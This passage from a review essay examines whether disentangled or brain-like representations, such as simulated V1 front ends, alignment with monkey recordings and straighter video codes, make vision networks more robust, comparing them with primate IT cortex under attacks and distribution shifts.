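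Another reviewer suspected that dimensionality explained the correlation. Codes that vary in many directions tend to predict the brain better, and their factors are less likely to overlap. Lindsey and Issa added a measure of dimensionality and found that it improved on classification accuracy much less than factorisation did for V4 and the higher areas. They consider high dimensionality one possible way to achieve factorisation, so they don't treat the two explanations as competing.

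One reviewer suggested computing the correlations separately for each type of network, because invariance might matter more among supervised networks. Lindsey and Issa declined, saying they had too few networks of each type, so part of the correlation could reflect differences between training methods. A reviewer also noted that the choice of factors is subjective, and Lindsey and Issa agreed that a method for discovering the relevant factors would be better.

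In a simulation in the paper, a linear classifier trained on a handful of noisy examples learned two variables more accurately when their directions were perpendicular. The advantage disappeared with many examples. Lindsey and Issa think it would persist with more examples in real vision, which has far more dimensions, but they haven't shown this.

In the final reviews, the reviewers accepted the correlation as convincing, with the reservation that nobody had yet used factorisation to build a better model of the brain. Building one would test whether raising factorisation makes a network more like the brain, which comparing existing networks can't show. Lindsey and Issa also did not test OOD accuracy, and a network can match IT well and still fail on noisy photographs or unseen combinations. In his slides, Lindsey cites work by Ying and colleagues (2023) as showing that training for factorisation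 can improve OOD performance.

### Many tasks and the cost of firing

Training increased the separation between factors, even though most of these networks were not trained to separate them. One explanation is that learning many tasks produces the separation. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained networks on several classification tasks at once. The networks developed "abstract" codes, in which a readout for one variable keeps working when the other variables change. This is a stronger property than a high factorisation score, as the three-entry code for squares and circles shows.

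Suppose an animal judges fruit by size s and redness r. One task might be to pick fruit with s + r above some threshold, and another to pick fruit with s − r above it. A network that learns only the first task can discard everything except s + r. To do both tasks, it must keep two separate quantities. Further tasks of this kind, such as one based on 2s + r, require no new quantities, because if a linear readout can recover s and r from a code, it can also compute any weighted sum of them. As tasks accumulate, representing s and r directly comes to take fewer resources than storing a separate answer for each task.

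This argument explains why each factor should have a consistent direction, but not why the directions should be perpendicular. A code with entries s and s + r would also work for every task. Something else, such as noise or a limit on the size of the weights, is needed to make the directions perpendicular.

Whittington and colleagues (2023) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, under suitable conditions, two biological constraints favour a stronger separation, in which each neuron responds to a single factor. The constraints are that a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, and that both spikes and connections use energy.

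Suppose two factors, s and r, vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. A cell that encodes one of them needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing from going below zero, so two cells, one for each factor, fire at an average total of 2. If the code is rotated by 45°, one cell encodes (s + r)/√2 and the other (s − r)/√2. Each of these can fall to −1.41 when both factors are at an extreme, so each cell needs a baseline of 1.41, and the average total rises to 2.83. The rotated code distinguishes the same inputs equally well but uses 41% more spikes.

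Separating the factors saves energy only if their extreme values occur together. If the two factors are never extreme at once, so that |s| + |r| is at most 1, the mixed cells need baselines of only 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, while the single-factor cells still need a total of 2. Energy limits then favour mixing, so this theory predicts that the brain will separate some factors and mix others.

The two explanations make different predictions about single cells. Learning many tasks allows any rotation of the code, whereas the energy argument favours particular axes. Lindsey and Issa can't distinguish between the two from their results, because their score doesn't change when the code is rotated. They note that factorised populations could consist of cells that each encode one variable, separate regions for different variables, or cells that all encode several variables.

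### Networks trained on distance, position and pose

If IT keeps information about pose, recognising objects may not be its only function. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks need to be trained to classify objects to resemble the ventral stream. They rendered up to 100 million images of 548 object models from 117 categories, showing each object in a random position and pose against a random background. They then trained networks of the same design on the same images, changing only what the networks had to estimate.

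The table gives the average match with V1, V2, V4 and IT for ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training task | Match with the ventral stream |
|---|---|
| Distance to the object | 0.399 |
| Object category | 0.412 |
| All spatial and classification tasks | 0.411 |
| Object category, on ImageNet photographs | 0.430 |

A network trained to output one number, the distance to the object, matched the ventral stream almost as well as a network trained on 117 categories. The better a network estimated distance, position or rotation, the better it matched the brain, as earlier studies had found for classification. So the resemblance between good classifiers and the ventral stream is weak evidence that the ventral stream evolved for classification.

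Xie and colleagues found that the networks had learned very similar codes, especially in their early and middle layers. Part of their explanation is that a network trained on one variable also learns to represent others that vary in its training images, instead of becoming invariant to them. This plausibly happens when a network is trained to estimate distance. A large object far away can fill as much of the image as a small one nearby, so estimating distance requires some information about what the object is.

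Training a network on every task at once made its code match the brain's no better than training on categories alone, so these results don't support the idea that learning many tasks makes a network's code more like the brain's. But they don't refute Johnston and Fusi, who studied how the code is arranged, because a network could separate its factors better without raising its match score.

The score may also be too coarse to reveal such differences. The networks' representations diverged in the last layers, especially in those trained on rotation. Xie and colleagues suspect that current comparisons with the brain miss many such subtle differences. The spatially trained networks matched primates less well than the classifiers did on a behavioural benchmark, but that benchmark tests only categorisation, so it probably favours networks trained to categorise.

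## Whether brain-inspired constraints make networks more robust

Lindsey and Issa compared existing networks with the brain, but testing whether a more brain-like network would be more robust requires changing the network. Some researchers have put a simulated visual area in front of a network or arranged its parts like the regions of the cortex. Others have trained networks to match neural recordings from mice and monkeys.

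For such experiments to support disentangling, four claims have to hold:

1. The brain separates the factors of variation.
2. This separation contributes to the brain's robustness.
3. Building the same separation into a network makes the network more robust.
4. A non-biological change of similar strength doesn't help as much.

Partial evidence suggests that the brain separates factors. Many face cells respond to a weighted sum of shape and appearance, and object identity overlaps less with pose and background in IT than in V4. There is much less evidence that this separation makes the brain robust. When Lindsey and Issa rotated the class averages in their recordings, a classifier became worse at naming objects, but they did not test it on new kinds of images.

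The last claim needs a control experiment. Suppose a brain-like layer raises accuracy on noisy images by ten points, but slightly blurring the images raises it by the same amount. The layer would still be useful, but the result would give no reason to attribute the gain to its brain-like design.

### A simulated V1 in front of a network

The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first cortical stage of the ventral stream. Many of its cells respond to edges or stripes of one orientation and width in one small part of the image. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons. They then attacked each network with tiny perturbations. The networks that predicted V1 better kept more of their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the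 three adversarially trained networks.

They then replaced the first block of several networks with a simulated V1. It has three stages:

1. A bank of fixed filters responds to stripes of various orientations and widths. The researchers drew the filters' settings at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in V1.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate V1's simple cells by setting negative responses to zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes wherever exactly the light and dark bands fall.
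3. Every unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its activity, as in the spike counts of real neurons.

The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes in a simulated window of 25 ms, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57, which is larger than the average response. Later layers have to combine many units to recover the signal.

Those later layers train on ImageNet as usual. The table compares the resulting ResNet-50 with a plain one and with two non-biological defences. One is adversarial training, and the other is training on stylised images and on noise designed to cause errors.

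| ResNet-50 | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Noise and stylised images | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| Simulated V1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

The simulated V1 has the best average over attacks and corruptions, at 45.6% against 42.3% for adversarial training, and it adds no training overhead. But it gains 34.7 points on attacks and only 1.2 on corruptions, where training on noise and stylised images gains 13.8. On each type of perturbation separately, a non-biological method does better.

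Dapello and colleagues attacked their network more carefully than Duan and colleagues did. They averaged the gradient over ten draws of the noise at every step, and confirmed that more steps and larger perturbations made the attack stronger, until accuracy reached 0%. However, the benchmark's perturbations were very small. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel allowed a change of at most 1/255, compared with the 8/255 common in tests on CIFAR-10.

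### How much of the gain comes from noise

Dapello and colleagues also removed or altered one component at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full simulated V1.

| Change | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
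| No filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters for broad stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter settings drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Removing the noise eliminates 30.6 of the 34.7 points gained against attacks. But adding the same noise to the first block of a plain ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full gain in average accuracy over attacks and corruptions, and the filters without noise produced about a fifth. Noise and filters together therefore improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because a trainable first block can adapt to the noise in ways that fixed filters can't.

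Random noise can make a network look robust by confusing the attacker. To test for this, the researchers trained the network with noise and switched the noise off during the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so training with noise must have made the later layers more robust.

Similarity to V1 therefore explains little of the robustness. The versions with and without noise predict real V1 responses about equally well, yet accuracy under attack is 51.1% with noise and 20.5% without it. Copying the monkeys' distribution of filter settings made no measurable difference against attacks and only a small one against corruptions. It may matter more on other images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated the comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset, and reports that uniform settings lowered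 robustness to corruptions by 8.72% in relative terms, compared with about 3% in the 2020 experiment.

Similarity to V1 could be a result of robustness rather than a cause, which would also explain the original correlation between the two. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that making a network more robust makes it more like V1, including in how the variation in its activity spreads over different directions.

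A simple method not based on the brain, blurring, can also make networks more robust. Many networks shrink their internal images by skipping positions, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. Blurring the images first prevents this. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, an AlexNet with such blurring was about as robust to attacks as an AlexNet with the simulated V1, and both were more robust than the original. The study also generated images that each network represented almost exactly as it did a natural image. People recognised the blurring network's images much more often than those from the network with the simulated V1, so the blurring network was closer to human perception on this test.

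*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the simulation to include the processing that comes before the cortex. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes an ensemble of simulated V1s, each suited to a particular attack or corruption. Tailoring a front end this way requires knowing the likely perturbations in advance, so it loses some of the appeal of a general biological defence.

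*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* tests a much more detailed V1 model. After all the networks had trained on clean handwritten digits, the V1 model classified digits with added pixel noise far better than convolutional networks did. To check whether internal noise explained the difference, the researchers randomly switched off units in the convolutional networks during training, which helped little. This control helps separate the effect of the model's biological structure from that of noise, but switching units off differs from adding noise that grows with activity, and digits are very easy to classify.

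None of these front ends tests disentangling. A V1 filter responds to a stripe in one place, so the activity of many filters changes whether an object is turned, moved or replaced with another. In DiCarlo and Cox's account, object manifolds are still tangled at this stage, and later areas untangle them. Dapello and colleagues manipulated filters, nonlinearities and noise, but did not measure how well the network separated object, pose or background.

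### Training networks to match recordings

Another approach uses neural recordings during training. The network classifies images as usual, but must also give certain images codes that match an animal's neural responses to them. Training minimises

L = classification loss + λ · alignment loss

where λ sets the importance of the match. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, review the earlier experiments and add a new one.

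Li and colleagues (2019) were among the first to use brain activity to make a network more robust. They used a model to generate mouse V1 responses to images and calculated how similar the responses to each pair of images were. They did the same for an early layer of a ResNet-18 and penalised differences between the two sets of similarities. The network became more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks on small greyscale photographs. Dapello and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which aspects of mouse V1 helped, and that mice see much less sharply than monkeys or people.

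Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify Tiny ImageNet images and predict monkey V1 responses at the same time. It became more robust to 9 of 14 corruptions, and its robustness rose steadily as they added neural data.

These gains could come from the content of the recordings or simply from giving the network a second task. Shuffling the responses, so that each image is paired with the neural response to another image, can help distinguish these explanations because it preserves the responses' overall statistics but removes their information about the images. When Federer and colleagues (2020) aligned a network with monkey V1, its accuracy rose and it became more robust to wrong labels in the training set. Shuffled responses and random numbers with similar statistics produced comparable improvements, so the content of the recordings hardly mattered for these two measures.

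Recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex might do more, since IT separates objects from pose and background better than earlier areas do. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) aligned the late layers of a network with IT in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. According to Jain and colleagues, the network then matched IT better even for new animals and images, made choices more like people's, and was more robust to attacks. Dapello, Kar and colleagues conclude that alignment with the brain leads to more robust behaviour, and they call for larger neural datasets.

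Jain and colleagues aligned a network with V1, V4 and IT at the same time. They used CORnet-Z, a small network with one block for each area, and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The neural data came from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 19 corruptions absent from training.

The study compared three ways of measuring the match between the network's code and the neural responses. Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) passes the two through separate small networks and maximises the correlation between the outputs. InfoNCE makes the code for an image more similar to the neural response to that image than to the responses to other images. VICReg makes the code and the response similar while keeping each entry varied across images and different entries uncorrelated.

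| Alignment method | Corruptions with a significant gain over training without neural data | Corruptions where real data beat shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA | None | All 19 |
| InfoNCE | 1 | None |
| VICReg | 4 | 9 |

(The abstract counts two gains for InfoNCE, but the results describe only one, for changed contrast.)

The DCCA results show why both comparisons are necessary. The network trained on real recordings did better than the one trained on shuffled recordings on every corruption, but no better than one trained without neural data, so the difference came mainly from the harm done by shuffled recordings. InfoNCE produced one gain over training without neural data, but that gain did not depend on pairing the images with the right responses.

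The VICReg results are the best evidence that the recordings themselves help. Accuracy improved on images with changed contrast, changed saturation, fog and frost, and for at least three of these it was also higher with the real data than with the shuffled data. Still, 15 of the 19 corruptions showed no reliable gain, and the network classified only about 45% of clean images correctly, so the result may not carry over to stronger networks. A more demanding control would replace the recordings with the responses of another artificial network. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from copying a good second code, whatever its origin.

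Aligning a network with IT copies whatever separation IT has, along with everything else in the recordings, so a gain in robustness can't be credited to the separation. In the new experiment, VICReg's penalty on correlated entries comes closest to a disentangling constraint, but it applies to the ten outputs of a small side network, and uncorrelated entries can still mix factors. The runs with shuffled data also used the penalty. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether alignment separated the factors in the network's own layers.

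### Straighter paths through the code

People's perception of natural video follows a straighter path over time than the pixels do, as Hénaff and colleagues showed in 2019. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, looked for the same property in networks. If xₜ is the code of frame t, the step to that frame is

vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

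and the curvature is the angle between successive steps. Three frames with codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a curvature of 0°. If the third code is (1, 1) instead, the path turns by 90°.

If a network encodes position along its own direction, separate from other factors, a steadily moving object traces a straight path through the representation. But the path is also straight if the network encodes position along one direction for squares and another for circles, and a position readout trained only on squares would then fail on circles.

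Harrington and colleagues found that ordinary image classifiers usually made the paths traced by video frames more curved than they were in the pixels. Adversarial training made the paths straighter, in most cases straighter than in the pixels. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that reduced curvature more were also more accurate under adversarial attack. An adversarially trained network also gave steadier predictions from frame to frame, even on videos unlike its training images.

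The effect did not extend to other kinds of robustness. Networks that do well on corrupted images did not straighten video this way, and neither did networks that use blurring to prevent false patterns. V1-like filters straightened the early stages of a network, but the later layers could bend the paths again. Straightness is also undesirable in some tasks, such as outlining the objects in each frame, where the network has to follow every movement in detail.

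These networks were trained for other purposes, so the results show that adversarial training straightens codes but do not establish whether straightening makes a network robust. Other training methods can also produce straight codes. Goroshin and colleagues (2015) used a straightness constraint to help predict video frames, and Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, note that some self-supervised objectives, which need no labels, also straighten codes. Adversarial training has no known biological counterpart, so a human-like property can arise from a method that does not imitate the brain.

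### A network laid out like the cortex

*The Geometry of Cortical Computation* (Hill, Zhang and Prasetio, 2025) presents *VCNet*, a network that copies the layout of the visual cortex on a larger scale. The network has one pathway for what an object is and another for where it is and how it moves, with connections between them. Another connection runs from the last stage back to the first and predicts the first stage's activity. Hill and colleagues describe the two pathways as a way to learn disentangled representations, with identity in one and pose and motion in the other.

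*VCNet* reports results on two datasets. On small greyscale pictures of animal patterns, a compact version of the network reached 92.1% accuracy, against 81.8% for the best rival of similar size. On photographs from a light field camera, which records the direction of light as well as its brightness, the network reached 74.4%, against 72.1% for the next best. All four accuracies in the second comparison match multiples of 1/43, which suggests a test set of only 43 images. If so, the network classified one more image correctly than the next best.

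Hill and colleagues present the results as a step towards more robust networks, but neither test involves attacks, corruptions or a deliberate distribution shift. They did not remove the pathways or the backward connection to see which mattered, or measure what each pathway represents. Both pathways feed the same final classifier, and nothing in the training requires one to discard pose or the other to discard identity. The experiment therefore shows that a small network of this design can classify two kinds of image well, but it provides no evidence about disentangling or robustness.

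### How robust are IT neurons?

The argument for copying the brain depends on the brain being more robust than the networks. This was hard to check for adversarial perturbations, because the strongest attacks need detailed knowledge of the target system. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, found a way to attack inferior temporal cortex (IT) through a model of it.

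In one experiment, researchers recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex and trained a network to predict each site's response to an image. They designed image perturbations to alter the network's predictions, showed the perturbed images to the monkey, and used the recorded responses to improve the network. They repeated this over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the smallest perturbations became 2.7 times as effective.

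To compare sites with units in networks, they divided the largest change a perturbation of size ε could cause by the normal spread of responses:

sensitivity = average of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here r is the response, x the image, δ the perturbation and σ the standard deviation of responses to ordinary images. Changing one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size √3 ≈ 1.73, because it changes three colour values by 1 each. A perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image changes each colour value by less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

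Sites in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex were about ten times less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than units in the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap between IT and the adversarially trained networks may be larger than measured, because the researchers could attack the networks with full knowledge of their weights but had only an approximate model of the monkey. A better model could only reveal more sensitivity in IT.

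Small perturbations also overrode the sites' apparent category preferences. On average, a perturbation of about size 4 made images from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as images from its most preferred one. At size 10, the altered images drove the sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. The altered images usually didn't look like that category.

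Guo and colleagues' attacks don't show that a monkey would mistake one object for another, because they targeted each site separately and the monkeys only had to look at the images. If the brain averages over a hundred cells, an attack that strongly affects one of them may barely change the average. An attack on all of them at once might succeed, but designing one would require a model of the whole population.

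The result weakens one reason for copying IT, because adversarial training has already made individual network units as robust as IT neurons without using any neural data. Standard networks could still gain from becoming more like IT, which is consistent with the improvement from aligning a network with IT recordings.

### Readouts from IT on new kinds of image

IT looks more impressive when the images change in style or source. In *Primate Inferotemporal Cortex Neurons Generalize Better to Novel Image Distributions*, Gusti Bagus, Marques and colleagues (2022) trained a linear readout on images from one domain and tested it on twelve others. They used the activity of 71 IT sites, and for each network they chose the number of units that matched IT's accuracy in the training domain.

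Inferior temporal (IT) cortex and the networks both started at 73% accuracy on a two-choice task, where guessing gives 50%. On the new domains, accuracy fell to 68% for IT and 60% for the networks, so IT kept 18 of its 23 points above chance and the networks kept 10. The networks remained less accurate than IT however many units the researchers sampled.

This is the best evidence here that IT has a useful kind of robustness. Because the readouts were equally simple, the difference must lie in the codes. But Gusti Bagus and colleagues did not test whether the difference arises because IT separates the factors. A monkey's visual system also develops over years of experience with moving objects in changing light, which could produce a more general code whether or not that code separates the factors. The researchers suggest that making networks more like IT would improve generalisation, but such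 a comparison can't test that prediction.

It is also uncertain how well researchers can measure similarity to IT under a shift. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MacaqueITBench, a collection of recordings, mostly from IT, from seven monkeys that saw 8,233 different images. The researchers fitted linear models that predict neural responses from the codes of eight networks. They tested these models on images left out of the fitting, such as the quarter with the highest contrast.

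Neural predictivity fell for every network. It dropped to 66% of its value on ordinary test images in the best case, a CLIP model on images with a high colour temperature, and to 20% in the worst, a vision transformer on highly saturated images. The drop was larger when the test images were further from their nearest training images in the network's own representation.

Part of the fall may come from the test itself, because highly saturated images vary less in saturation and so leave less variation to predict. The drop means that the fitted relation between IT and the networks changed, not that either failed to recognise anything. A network can therefore score well on a standard comparison with IT and still model IT poorly on unusual images, which are the ones that matter for robustness.

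### Brain similarity and scale

For some years, networks that classified objects better also predicted IT better. Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this trend had reversed, and that networks became worse at predicting IT as they became more accurate on ImageNet. To remove this trade-off, Linsley and colleagues propose a training routine called the neural harmonizer, which aligns a network's features with those that people use.

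Over roughly the same period, networks became much more robust to distortion. CLIP, which came close to human accuracy on shuffled images, differs from older networks mainly in its training data, objective and design, and it wasn't trained on neural recordings. Networks can therefore approach human robustness without deliberately copying the brain. They may become less like IT in the process, but the two trends come from different sets of networks and so don't prove this.

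Networks can also become more adversarially robust without becoming more similar to the higher visual areas. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with monkeys by how strongly each one's representation of an image favours one class over another. Nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to V4 and IT than other networks were, even though their representations differed clearly from those of ordinary networks. In contrast, Dapello and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained networks were among the best models of V1 they tested. Resisting small perturbations may therefore make a network's early stages more like the brain, but not its representation of objects.

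Lindsey and Issa found that networks with more factorised codes match inferior temporal (IT) cortex better, but neither a better match nor a stronger shape bias is the same as greater robustness.

Better training data could explain much of the brain's advantage without any special code. In the doctoral thesis *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) argues that generalisation depends heavily on the diversity of the training data, as well as on the network's design and the size of the dataset. In this account, diverse data leads networks to develop invariant codes, which then work on new kinds of image. Madan also tries to improve generalisation by imitating the human "visual diet", the range of views and conditions that people see. This approach is also inspired by biology, but it changes the training data without specifying how the network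 should represent it.
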